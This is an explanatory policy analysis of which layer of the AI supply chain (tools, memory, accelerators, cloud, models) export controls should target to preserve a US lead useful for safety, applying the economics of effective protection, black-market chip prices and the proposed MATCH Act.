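# Which layer of the AI supply chain to restrict to preserve a safety-relevant lead

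## The five layers and what a lead consists of

Export controls on artificial intelligence are government rules that ban or require a license for foreign sales of what AI developers need: chipmaking machines, memory, processors, computing time or the models themselves. The United States has used them against China since October 2022, largely to stay ahead in the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Some people who work on AI safety also support them because a developer with a comfortable lead could slow down and make its systems safer before a rival caught up. But a control also raises costs for foreign firms that need the restricted item and protects foreign firms that make substitutes from competition. The balance of these effects depends on which stage of the supply chain the government restricts.

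The AI supply chain has five layers: tools, memory, accelerators, cloud and models. The leading state is the one that imposes a control to stay ahead, and the restricted state is the one it targets. In most current cases, these are the United States and China, respectively.

### From lithography machine to trained model

The supply chain for an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, a chip built for training and running AI models, begins in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, and EUV light prints the finest patterns. Machines for the next best technique, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, come from ASML and, in much smaller numbers, from Nikon in Japan. A chip plant also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material, which come mainly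 from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share in every type of tool except lithography. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of market shares at each layer, finds that foreign firms still hold about three quarters of the Chinese tool market. But since mid-2024, the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen by about 3 percent a year, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 percent a year. One of them, Naura, overtook Tokyo Electron and KLA in China at the end of 2025.

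The ASML machine goes to a Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) plant in Taiwan. TSMC makes the Blackwell for Nvidia, which designs the chip but owns no factory. In *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, Bown and Wang (2024) trace this split between design and manufacturing to 1987, when TSMC was founded as the first contract chipmaker. A leading plant now costs around $20 billion, so very few companies compete. By Rhodium Group's count, TSMC's capacity for chips finer than the 7-nanometre generation is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's main foundry. Export controls keep the best tools out of SMIC's plants, so it cannot move to a finer generation without losing many more chips to defects. Meanwhile, TSMC and Samsung are shifting most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below.

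A fast processor needs equally fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and TSMC mounts eight such stacks beside the Blackwell's processor in one package. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea have about 85 percent of the world market, and Micron of the United States has the rest. China's hope is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which planned to mass-produce an older generation, HBM3, in 2026, though Rhodium Group considers that plan unproven. CXMT is only two or three years behind in ordinary memory, and its share of world capacity has risen from 10 to over 16 percent since 2024. Memory makers improve as they produce more. Bown and Wang cite a study of ordinary memory chips between 1974 and 1992 in which unit costs fell by 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. A control that gives a Chinese memory maker new customers may therefore also help it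 improve.

Nvidia shipped six million Blackwells in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend. Forecasts of its output vary widely because it is unclear what share of SMIC's chips work and how much of SMIC's capacity will go to accelerators rather than Huawei's phone processors. Rhodium Group forecasts 1.2 million Ascends in 2027 under pessimistic assumptions and more than six million under optimistic ones, but a shortage of HBM could keep the number of finished accelerators below either figure. Huawei's flagship system also needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power.

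Most finished accelerators end up in data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this cloud layer outside China, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei serve the Chinese market. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China 15 percent.

In the last step a lab runs thousands of accelerators for weeks or months to produce a model, which consists of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Supply is much less concentrated here. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three American frontier companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) with dozens of Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are among the best known of the Chinese companies. Most Chinese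 labs publish their weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models), while the leading American labs sell access and keep their weights private.

The number of indispensable suppliers grows along the chain, from one maker of EUV machines to three makers of HBM to dozens of labs. Fewer suppliers should make a control easier to enforce. But the suppliers with the fewest competitors are Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean, so Washington must either persuade their governments or extend US law to the suppliers' factories.

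### How American export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. Its basic tool is the licence requirement. The bureau keeps a list of items with technical descriptions (for accelerators, performance thresholds) and specifies the destinations for which an exporter must apply for a licence. It also announces how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, which the press usually calls a ban. Under case-by-case review it approves some sales, often with conditions. A government can therefore loosen a control considerably without changing the list of items.

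The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers. Once the bureau lists a company, anyone selling it goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence, in many cases even for ordinary goods. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, SMIC since 2020, and Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of storage chips, since 2022. Rhodium Group describes the listing of Yangtze Memory as a heavy blow, yet the company had 13 percent of the world market for its type of chip by early 2026. Restricting buyers by name also encourages diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a forbidden buyer, usually through a third country.

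US jurisdiction normally covers goods in the United States and American goods wherever they are. The foreign direct product rule extends it to foreign-made items that meet two conditions. First, specified American technology or software must have contributed to the item, either directly or through the equipment of the factory that made it. Second, the rule must name the type of item, its buyer or its destination country. Practically every advanced chip plant uses American tools and design software, so advanced chips nearly always meet the first condition, and whether the rule applies usually depends on the second. The United States used this rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. A companion "de minimis" rule covers foreign products in which controlled American components exceed a set share of the value, typically 25 percent.

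These rules also apply in third countries. The US government holds that Huawei's own accelerators contain American technology and therefore violate US controls. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei's attempts to sell small quantities to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia failed under the threat of an American reaction. In October 2025 China announced a similar rule, requiring a licence for magnets from any country that contain as little as 0.1 percent of Chinese dysprosium or terbium, two rare earth metals. It then postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

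All of this law developed around objects that cross a border. It fits rented computing poorly because a lab that logs in to a data centre abroad does not receive any physical goods.

### Leads in computing, capability and revenue

A claim that the United States is "ahead" in AI may refer to computing capacity, model quality or sales. The distinction matters because a single policy can improve the American position on one measure and weaken it on another. For example, when Nvidia sells accelerators to a Chinese lab under licence, American revenue rises but the American lead in computing shrinks.

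The lead in computing is the compute gap, which is the capacity available to firms in the leading state divided by that available to firms in the restricted state. Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of computing capacity in April 2025 imply a ratio of five to one, but they count machines by location and so leave out capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. The gap has probably widened since. According to Rhodium Group, American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

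The ratio between individual labs can be far higher. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites an estimate that a leading American lab has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 accelerators, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. China divides a smaller stock among many labs, which may account for part of the difference. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while a lack of computing power limited Chinese developers to tens of billions.

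Analysts usually express the lead in model capability in months. The latest official figure comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. That is close to the longer-run average from Epoch AI, whose index merges many benchmarks. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a figure of up to nine months.

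Other published figures put the gap at only a few percent, but they conflict less with the estimates in months than they seem to. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 scores 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of September 2025 scores 145.3, a difference of 8.7 points, or less than 6 percent. But the best score on that index has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8.7 points takes about seven and a half months.

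Even when the lead is measured in months, its size depends on the method. OpenAI's o3 had already passed Qwen3-Max's score in April 2025, so Qwen3-Max was five months behind on the day of its release, not seven and a half. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, therefore reports a low and a high figure for the gap at a given moment, and an estimate from fitted trends. The trend is steadier, but it depends on the choice of regression and hides any sudden break. People also often confuse Chinese models with open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this figure compares ways of releasing a model, so it is only a rough proxy for the gap between countries.

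A model can also match the frontier at one task and be far behind at another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as evidence against the belief in a lag of six to 12 months. A week later, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

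The newest evidence points to a wider gap. Huxiu reports that on 8 December 2026 the best Chinese model on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was four points. A revision of the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complex tasks, may account for some of the increase. It less easily explains the last six points, which were added in little more than a month as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. Eight months is therefore a reasonable working figure for the gap in late 2026, and more likely too low than too high. This figure covers only released models, and the labs' unreleased models could change it in either direction.

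The lead in revenue is the difference in what the two countries' labs earn from their models. Rhodium Group argues that weaker models could shut Chinese labs out of the most complex work, which may also be the most lucrative. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for open-weight models, against 31 percent for American ones. Free downloads earn the labs little, though, and some Chinese labs have started to require separate agreements from large commercial users. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that wide adoption has a benefit beyond revenue, because it helps Chinese labs improve their models and stay close to the frontier with little computing power. Low prices have been part of Chinese models' appeal, but this advantage may be disappearing on difficult work. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests and scores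 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 and scores 57.

The three leads reinforce each other, but only weakly. Revenue pays for computing, and computing makes better models possible. Yet while the gap in data-centre spending doubled from 2022 to 2025, Rhodium Group notes that Chinese labs narrowed the capability gap in the same years through more efficient methods, smuggled and rented accelerators, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of another).

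### What makes a lead safety-relevant

A safety-relevant lead is one large and lasting enough that the leader could slow down for safety work without being overtaken. How large that is depends on the rival's speed as well as on the distance. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured at its normal pace. It slows to a fraction v of that pace, and the rival advances at r times the same pace. The rival then draws level after

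T = L / (r − v) months,

provided that r is greater than v. With a lead of eight months and a rival that moves at the leader's normal pace (r = 1), a complete stop is safe for eight months and work at half speed for 16. A rival that moves half as fast again, which is plausible when it can copy what the leader has already found, catches a stationary leader in a little over five months. A rival at half the normal pace never catches a leader that also works at half speed.

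Export controls can act on either L or r. Cutting off computing power should lower r. Measures against distillation should also lower r if Chinese progress depends on American models, but nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much it does. A pause by the leader might also slow a rival that relies partly on the leader's outputs.

The formula also doesn't specify who the leader is. A lead can belong to a state or to a single firm, and at the end of 2026 the American lead is much longer than any one firm's. American companies hold the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, and the tenth model, with 51 points, is ahead of the best Chinese one. If Anthropic stopped work for eight months, OpenAI and Google would overtake it long before MiniMax did. The eight-month lead belongs to the United States as a whole, so American labs could use it for safety only if all the leading ones slowed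 down together, by agreement or because the government made them. Even then, they might not use the time well. Export controls cannot cause a joint slowdown, because they restrict foreign buyers and don't limit competition between American labs.

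## How effective protection measures the impact of a restriction

An export control slows the restricted state only until it can replace what it has lost. Its own manufacturers are one likely source of replacements. Controls can shelter them from competition but can also raise the price of their inputs. Trade economists measure the net effect with the effective rate of protection. They developed it for tariffs (taxes on imports), but it also works for export controls with some adjustments.

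Greenaway and Milner note in *Effective Protection, Policy Appraisal and Trade Policy Reform* (2003) that before the term "effective protection" existed, economists such as Taussig, Haberler and Meade knew it was a mistake to look at the tariff on an industry's product and ignore the tariffs on its materials. Max Corden turned this idea into a systematic measure in *The Structure of a Tariff System and the Effective Protective Rate* (1966), around the time Bela Balassa, Harry Johnson and Giorgio Basevi published similar work. Corden's *Effective Protection and I* (2005) discusses the influence of the Canadian economist Clarence Barber and how Australian policymakers used the measure.

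### Deriving the formula

Value added is what an industry earns from its output minus what it pays other industries for inputs. The remainder covers wages, interest and profit, so when value added per unit rises, the industry has both the money and the incentive to expand.

Let p be the world price of a product, and let a_i be the share of that price that goes on input i when all prices are world prices. Under free trade, value added per unit is

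V = p(1 − Σ a_i).

Now the government puts a tariff t on the product and a tariff t_i on each input. An imported unit of the product costs buyers p(1 + t), and local producers can charge the same. Each input costs them (1 + t_i) times as much as before. Value added per unit becomes

V′ = p[(1 + t) − Σ a_i(1 + t_i)].

The effective rate of protection, g, is the percentage change from V to V′:

g = (V′ − V) / V = (t − Σ a_i t_i) / (1 − Σ a_i).

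In the numerator, a tariff on the product adds t to every dollar of sales, like a subsidy, while a tariff on an input subtracts a_i t_i, like a tax. The denominator magnifies both effects because value added is only part of the price.

If the product and all its inputs carry the same tariff, g equals that tariff. If the product's tariff, t, is higher than those on the inputs, g is higher than t. If t is smaller than Σ a_i t_i, g is negative, so the industry is worse off than under free trade even though a tariff protects its own product.

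Most countries tax imports of finished goods more heavily than imports of materials, a pattern called tariff escalation. Greenaway and Milner write that it is hard to find a tariff system without it. A moderate tariff on finished goods can therefore give their domestic makers a lot of protection. A ban on selling accelerators to a state protects that state's own accelerator makers in the same way if the state can still buy memory and chipmaking tools freely.

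### A running example

The figures in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any company's costs. An accelerator sells for 100 at world prices. Its maker pays 40 for memory and 20 for wafers with the processors already printed on them, which leaves 40 of value added. A cloud firm spends 60 percent of its revenue on accelerators, with their cost spread over the years they last, and a model developer spends 60 percent of its revenue on computing. Neither buys anything else from other industries, so value added is 40 percent of revenue for both.

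With these shares, the formula becomes:

- accelerator maker: g = 2.5 t(accelerators) − t(memory) − 0.5 t(wafers)
- cloud firm: g = 2.5 t(computing) − 1.5 t(accelerators)
- model developer: g = 2.5 t(models) − 1.5 t(computing)

A 10 percent tariff on accelerators raises the maker's value added from 40 to 50, or by 25 percent. A 10 percent tariff on memory raises the maker's memory bill from 40 to 44, which lowers its value added by 10 percent. If both tariffs apply, value added is 46, and the effective rate is 15 percent.

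The tariff on accelerators also raises the cloud firm's costs from 60 to 66. If the firm cannot raise its prices, its value added falls by 15 percent. If it can, charging 6 percent more for computing leaves it as well off as before but reduces the model developer's value added by 9 percent. A restriction at one layer therefore protects the local firms in that layer and taxes the layers after it. How the later layers share the tax depends on which of them can raise prices.

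Exporters have the least room to raise prices when their inputs become more expensive. A Chinese developer that sells access to its models abroad has to compete with American developers at world prices, so t(models) is zero for those sales, however much the developer pays for computing at home. Economists call this effect of input tariffs anti-export bias.

### Export bans as implied tariffs

When the United States bans accelerator sales to China, no Chinese customs officer collects a tariff. But fewer accelerators reach China, and buyers bid up the price of those that do. A Chinese accelerator maker can then charge more, as it could behind a tariff, and a Chinese cloud firm has to pay more. The implied tariff is the percentage by which the restriction raises the item's price in the restricted state above the world price:

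implied tariff = (price in the restricted state / world price) − 1.

This number takes the place of t or t_i in Corden's formula, depending on whether the industry makes the restricted item or buys it.

One way to calculate the implied tariff is from the drop in sales. *Modeling semiconductor export restrictions and the US-China trade conflict* simulates a scenario in which the United States bans 80 percent of its semiconductor exports to China and other countries put a 400 percent tariff on theirs. The United States uses a ban in this scenario because its Constitution forbids export taxes. The two measures are equally strict if Chinese importers have a fixed budget, because at five times the price they can afford only a fifth as many chips. The equivalent tariff depends heavily on the assumption about demand. If buyers have good substitutes and demand has an elasticity of two, meaning that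 it falls about twice as fast as the price rises, a 124 percent tariff would cut sales by 80 percent.

The other way is to compare actual prices. Traders in China sell smuggled servers with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators each, and journalists have repeatedly asked them for prices. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, gives Chinese and American prices for that month and for late 2025. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* summarises Financial Times interviews with chip traders, published in June. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) gives the highest figure.

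| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Implied tariff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 14% | The Standard |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 82% | The Standard |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 175% | OODA Loop |
| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | a fifth to a sixth of that | 400–500% | Ferreira |

The B300 was off limits to China throughout this period, so a change in its legal status cannot explain the increase. Reuters' sources attributed the shortage to enforcement, particularly the prosecution in March of a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker that works with Nvidia. A poorly enforced ban acts like a low tariff, and stricter enforcement makes it act like a high one.

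The exact percentages are uncertain. If the US price in June was still $550,000, as Reuters had reported in April, the implied tariff was 100 percent rather than 175. The November figure is the top of a range of asking prices, and few buyers may actually pay that much. Smuggled servers also come without service or support from Nvidia, and a server with full support would presumably cost even more. Many large Chinese companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because they fear sanctions, so only a small and unusual group of buyers pays these prices.

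China's own restrictions also cause some of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that Chinese customs had frozen imports of chips that were legally approved for sale. The price gap reflects the combined effect of both governments' restrictions, and there is no simple way to separate them. Growing demand also widens the gap. In an open market, Chinese companies would meet new demand with imports at roughly the world price, but when imports are limited, new demand pushes up the local price instead.

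A bigger problem is that the implied tariff on a B300 server is not the rate of protection for a Chinese accelerator. The formula uses the increase in the price of the local product, and Huawei's accelerators are an imperfect substitute for Nvidia's, so their prices may have risen more slowly or faster than the B300's. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan, while the price of the B300 system doubled. The shortage has spread to substitutes, and Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that some of the largest Chinese technology companies are scrambling for Huawei chips. But these reports give no price for Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

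For cloud firms, the implied tariff on accelerators cannot rise very far unless rents rise too. In the running example, an implied tariff of 67 percent raises the cost of accelerators from 60 to 100, which is the firm's entire revenue at world prices. The implied tariff on the B300 had passed 67 percent by April 2026. Reuters reported that Chinese rents had also risen by then, to as much as 190,000 yuan a month for a server on a one-year contract. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan pays for itself in about three years, before electricity and other costs.

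### Who collects the price gap

In April 2026, the gap between the Chinese and American prices was about $450,000 per server. If a Chinese tariff had caused the gap, the Chinese treasury would have received the money. Under the export ban, most of it goes to smugglers and traders. Some of that pays for front companies and detours through third countries, and some compensates them for the risk of prison.

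If the leading state licenses a limited number of sales, the licensed company can charge the high Chinese price and keep the gap. The leading state can take a share through an export tax. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) argues that a duty announced in January 2026 is such a tax, because it is formally a tariff on US imports but falls on AI chips bound for China. If the restricted state chooses which of its companies may import, those companies get the gap, since they buy at close to the world price while their competitors pay the local price.

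Local makers of substitutes collect the price increase on everything they sell, and Corden's formula measures this protection. Anyone who already owns the restricted hardware also gets a windfall. A Chinese cloud firm that bought A100 servers years ago now has machines worth three times their late-2025 value.

Corden's formula leaves out these differences because local producers and users care about the price, not who receives the money. The recipient matters a great deal to the leading state, however. Money paid to Nvidia can fund American research, money paid to Huawei can fund the next Ascend chip, and money paid to smugglers gives them a reason to find new routes. Two controls with the same implied tariff can therefore have quite different effects on the lead a few years later.

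### Why a ban is harder to analyse than a tariff

A government sets a tariff's rate, which limits the local price. With a 10 percent tariff, an accelerator that sells for 100 abroad can be imported for 110, so nobody pays 115 for it locally. A ban sets no such limit, so the local price rises until demand falls to the number of accelerators that local makers and smugglers can supply. The market therefore determines the implied tariff, which changes whenever local supply changes, including when another control makes the local makers' inputs more expensive.

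Suppose that a ban has completely closed the Chinese accelerator market and that memory then becomes 10 percent more expensive. As before, memory makes up 40 percent of an accelerator's price, wafers 20 percent and the makers' value added 40 percent. Assume for illustration that buyers want 1 percent fewer accelerators for every 1 percent increase in the price, and that makers produce 1 percent fewer for every 1 percent fall in their value added per unit. If the price of accelerators rises by x percent, value added per unit changes by 2.5x − 10 percent. Supply then falls by 10 − 2.5x percent and demand by x percent, and these are equal when x = 10/3.5, or about 2.9.

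In an open market, where the price of accelerators could not rise, more expensive memory would have cost accelerator makers 10 percent of their value added. Here they lose only 2.9 percent because they can pass on most of the increase. If buyers hardly cut their purchases, the accelerator price rises by nearly 4 percent and the makers lose almost nothing. So when a state restricts memory as well as accelerators, cloud firms and model developers may bear most of the cost. Calculating the effective rate for each control separately and adding up the results would be a mistake.

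The formula also gives value added per unit, and a protected industry may sell far fewer units than the imports it replaces. Suppose the local price of accelerators doubles from 100 to 200 while a memory shortage halves a maker's output. The maker still gets some memory at the old price, from a stockpile or a long contract, so its value added per accelerator rises from 40 to 140, an effective rate of 250 percent. Even with half the output, its total value added rises by 75 percent. Its customers, however, receive half as many accelerators from it as before and none from abroad. A high effective rate therefore gives local firms a strong reason to expand, but it doesn't mean the restricted state has more computing capacity.

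Expanding under an export ban also carries a risk that expanding under an ordinary tariff does not. The Chinese government decides how long a Chinese tariff lasts, but the US government can lift an export ban at any time. A company that builds a factory because Nvidia's accelerators are unavailable may have to compete with Nvidia again before the factory has paid for itself.

### What the formula leaves out

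Corden's derivation assumes fixed input shares, but companies change what they buy when prices change. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies modify gaming processors to run AI workloads. A firm that can switch inputs always does at least as well as one that can't, so a calculation with free-trade shares exaggerates the harm from an expensive input. A calculation with the shares observed after firms adjust usually understates the harm, and Greenaway and Milner note that measured rates then tend to be too high. For an industry under export controls, these later shares are often the only ones available.

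World prices are also not fixed, because China is a large buyer and a control that keeps it out of the market leaves more for everyone else. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that after the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to accelerators in November, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Rental prices dipped as Asian data centres looked for American clients. A control on the cloud layer thus affected prices in the accelerator layer. If the world price falls, the gap between the Chinese price and the world price can widen even if the Chinese price doesn't rise.

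The formula compares prices at a single moment, so it leaves out the learning that lowers memory makers' costs. After a few years of protection, a weak local producer may have learned enough to compete without it. A shortage of inputs slows that learning, because a producer learns little while its plant stands idle.

The effective rate can mislead when an industry's inputs are worth more at world prices than its finished product. Economists call this negative value added, and it has occurred in countries that tried to replace imports at almost any cost. It may also be relevant to Chinese chipmaking, since a chip plant that throws away a large share of its output could be in this position. Suppose a plant uses inputs worth 110 to make accelerators worth 100, so its value added at world prices is −10. An implied tariff of 50 percent raises this to +40, which helps the plant, but the formula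 gives an effective rate of −500 percent. In such cases it is better to report the change in value added directly.

Trade theorists had found the main weaknesses of the formula by the mid-1970s. If firms can substitute between inputs and their own labour and capital, output and value added may move in opposite directions. Effective rates alone also do not predict where workers and investment will go. If an industry with a rate of 50 percent cannot find engineers or machines, it may grow less than one with a rate of 30 percent. James Anderson, one of the critics, wrote in 1998 that applied economists had kept calculating the rates "in cheerful disregard" of these weaknesses.

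Greenaway and Milner count themselves among those economists and defend the practice, arguing that the measure is easy to understand, needs relatively little data and robustly indicates which sectors a policy favours. The World Trade Organization was still publishing effective rates in its reviews of Papua New Guinea in 1999 and Bangladesh in 2000. Models of a whole economy handle substitution better, but they usually work with broad sectors, while policymakers often want to know about a particular product. Export controls on AI present the same difficulty, because memory, accelerators and the machines that make them may be subject to different rules.

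### Effective protection in global supply chains

Blanchard, Boice and Johnson (2025), in *Effective Protection with Global Value Chains*, attribute Corden's simple result to three strong assumptions: firms use inputs in fixed proportions, the country is too small to affect world prices, and imports are perfect substitutes for local products. Their version drops all three and changes what the effective rate measures, from the increase in value added per unit to a shift in demand.

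They treat value added as something that buyers purchase, namely the work of an industry's labour and capital. Let P(v, tariffs) be the price that buyers would pay for a quantity v of it under a given set of tariffs. The effective rate δ is the number that satisfies

(1 + δ) · P(v₀, old tariffs) = P(v₀, new tariffs),

where v₀ is the quantity before the tariffs changed. A δ of 15 percent means that the new tariffs increase demand for the industry's value added as much as a 15 percent subsidy to its buyers would. A negative δ is equivalent to a tax. This definition avoids the hardest part of the older debate, because it requires no prediction of how much the industry will produce. If demand goes up, either the price or the quantity must rise, or both, and in any case the tariffs are pulling labour and capital towards the industry.

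To calculate δ, the economists trace each tariff through tables of what industries in 80 countries and the rest of the world buy from one another. In this calculation, a tariff on an input has three effects. It increases demand for local producers of that input and for their suppliers. It encourages firms to replace inputs with their own labour and capital. It also raises costs for the industries that use the input, whose customers then buy elsewhere. Corden's formula includes only the higher costs, so it can leave out others who gain from the tariff.

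By this measure, the 2025 American tariffs on finished goods alone gave the US car industry an effective rate of protection of just over 14 percent. Tariffs on parts, metals and other inputs reduced it to 7.75 percent, less than the steel and textile industries received. The results also show that American tariffs on finished cars raised demand for the Canadian and Mexican car industries, which were largely exempt, and lowered it for other major exporters.

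An export control should have similar effects beyond its target. If South Korean companies can no longer sell memory to China, demand rises for Chinese memory makers and their Chinese toolmakers, and falls for the South Korean companies and their suppliers. In a market closed to imports, a Chinese accelerator maker's customers cannot switch to foreign suppliers when its costs rise, which weakens the third effect, as in the example of more expensive memory.

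The study covers only tariffs, though, and is hard to apply to export bans for two reasons. Its tables put all electronics in one sector, so they cannot separate memory from accelerators, and its main calculation uses a linear approximation that works best for small changes. When the approximation was tested on a simplified model with the 2025 tariffs, it gave the iron and steel industry an effective rate of 55 percent, compared with 71 percent from the exact calculation, although the general pattern across sectors hardly changed. Blanchard and colleagues warn that the approximation probably understates the effects considerably for a hypothetical trade war with 150 percent tariffs, and the implied tariff on B300 servers may have passed that level in June 2026. Corden's formula is therefore still more practical for comparing layers, as long as its results are used only to show who gains, who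 loses and roughly by how much.

Neither version measures welfare. In the running example, a 10 percent implied tariff adds 10 to the accelerator maker's value added per unit, but its customers pay that 10. They also lose the accelerators they can no longer afford, and the country uses labour and capital to make something it could have bought more cheaply abroad. Blanchard and colleagues leave out these losses to buyers and hold total consumption and exchange rates constant. A ban could therefore give Huawei a very high effective rate while making China as a whole poorer.

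## Lithography tools: the EUV ban and the proposed MATCH Act

China has never received an EUV machine. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch government stopped ASML's first EUV sale to a Chinese customer at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which were still legal, and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. They probably have over 300 running. The Netherlands has restricted some DUV models since 2023. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cut China off from all immersion DUV machines and make it harder to maintain the ones it already has.

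### What Chinese fabs can make without EUV

The width of the finest lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

width = k × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process. Immersion DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. For the EUV machines in general use, the figures are 13.5 and 0.33. If k is 0.3 for both, DUV prints lines about 43 nanometres wide and EUV lines about 12 nanometres wide.

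The name of a chip generation is only a label, and the finest lines on a 7-nanometre chip are about 20 nanometres wide. A fab (a chip plant) can still print them with DUV by splitting the pattern into several exposures whose lines interleave. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, and Huawei's Ascend processors are now made with the same method.

Every extra exposure takes machine time and requires more etching and deposition, so a fab gets fewer wafers out of the same machines. Each extra step can also ruin chips. If 1 percent fail at each of 30 extra steps, 74 percent survive. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's Ascend processors worked, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent, the usual figure for such chips. If a wafer has room for 60 processors, the fab gets 36 good ones at a 60 percent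 yield and 24 at 40 percent, so each good processor costs 50 percent more at the lower yield even if the wafer costs the same. Huawei's yield may well have improved since early 2025, but the extra exposures still take machine time.

### What the MATCH Act would restrict

Members of both parties introduced the bill in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. The House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets rules for whole countries and stricter rules for particular plants.

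The countrywide rules apply to China and a few other states, including Russia and Iran. They cover tools that none of these states makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The bill names several such tools, including all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay", and the equipment HBM makers need to form the vertical connections in stacked memory. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine lines up one exposure with the next, and existing controls use it as the threshold for which DUV machines are too good to sell. The bill's test is based on Chinese capabilities on the day it becomes law, so a later Chinese breakthrough would not automatically take a tool off the list.

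The stricter rules would ban nearly all supplies to plants that make advanced chips, and to every plant of CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and Yangtze Memory, the five companies listed in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. They would also apply to the plants of Chinese toolmakers, which would lose access to American and allied components. A foreign product sold to any of these buyers would fall under US law if it contained any controlled American content, whereas the usual threshold is 25 percent of the product's value. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt.

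Both sets of rules also cover servicing, which the bill defines broadly to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and advice on maintenance practices.

The US government would have 150 days to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt matching controls. If any refused, it would have to impose American controls on their companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the government would do this through the foreign direct product rule, and that a company that defied the rule could lose access to American technology. The bill also allows a less direct method, restricting the American components that go into foreign tools. This is a serious threat because ASML makes its DUV light sources in San Diego.

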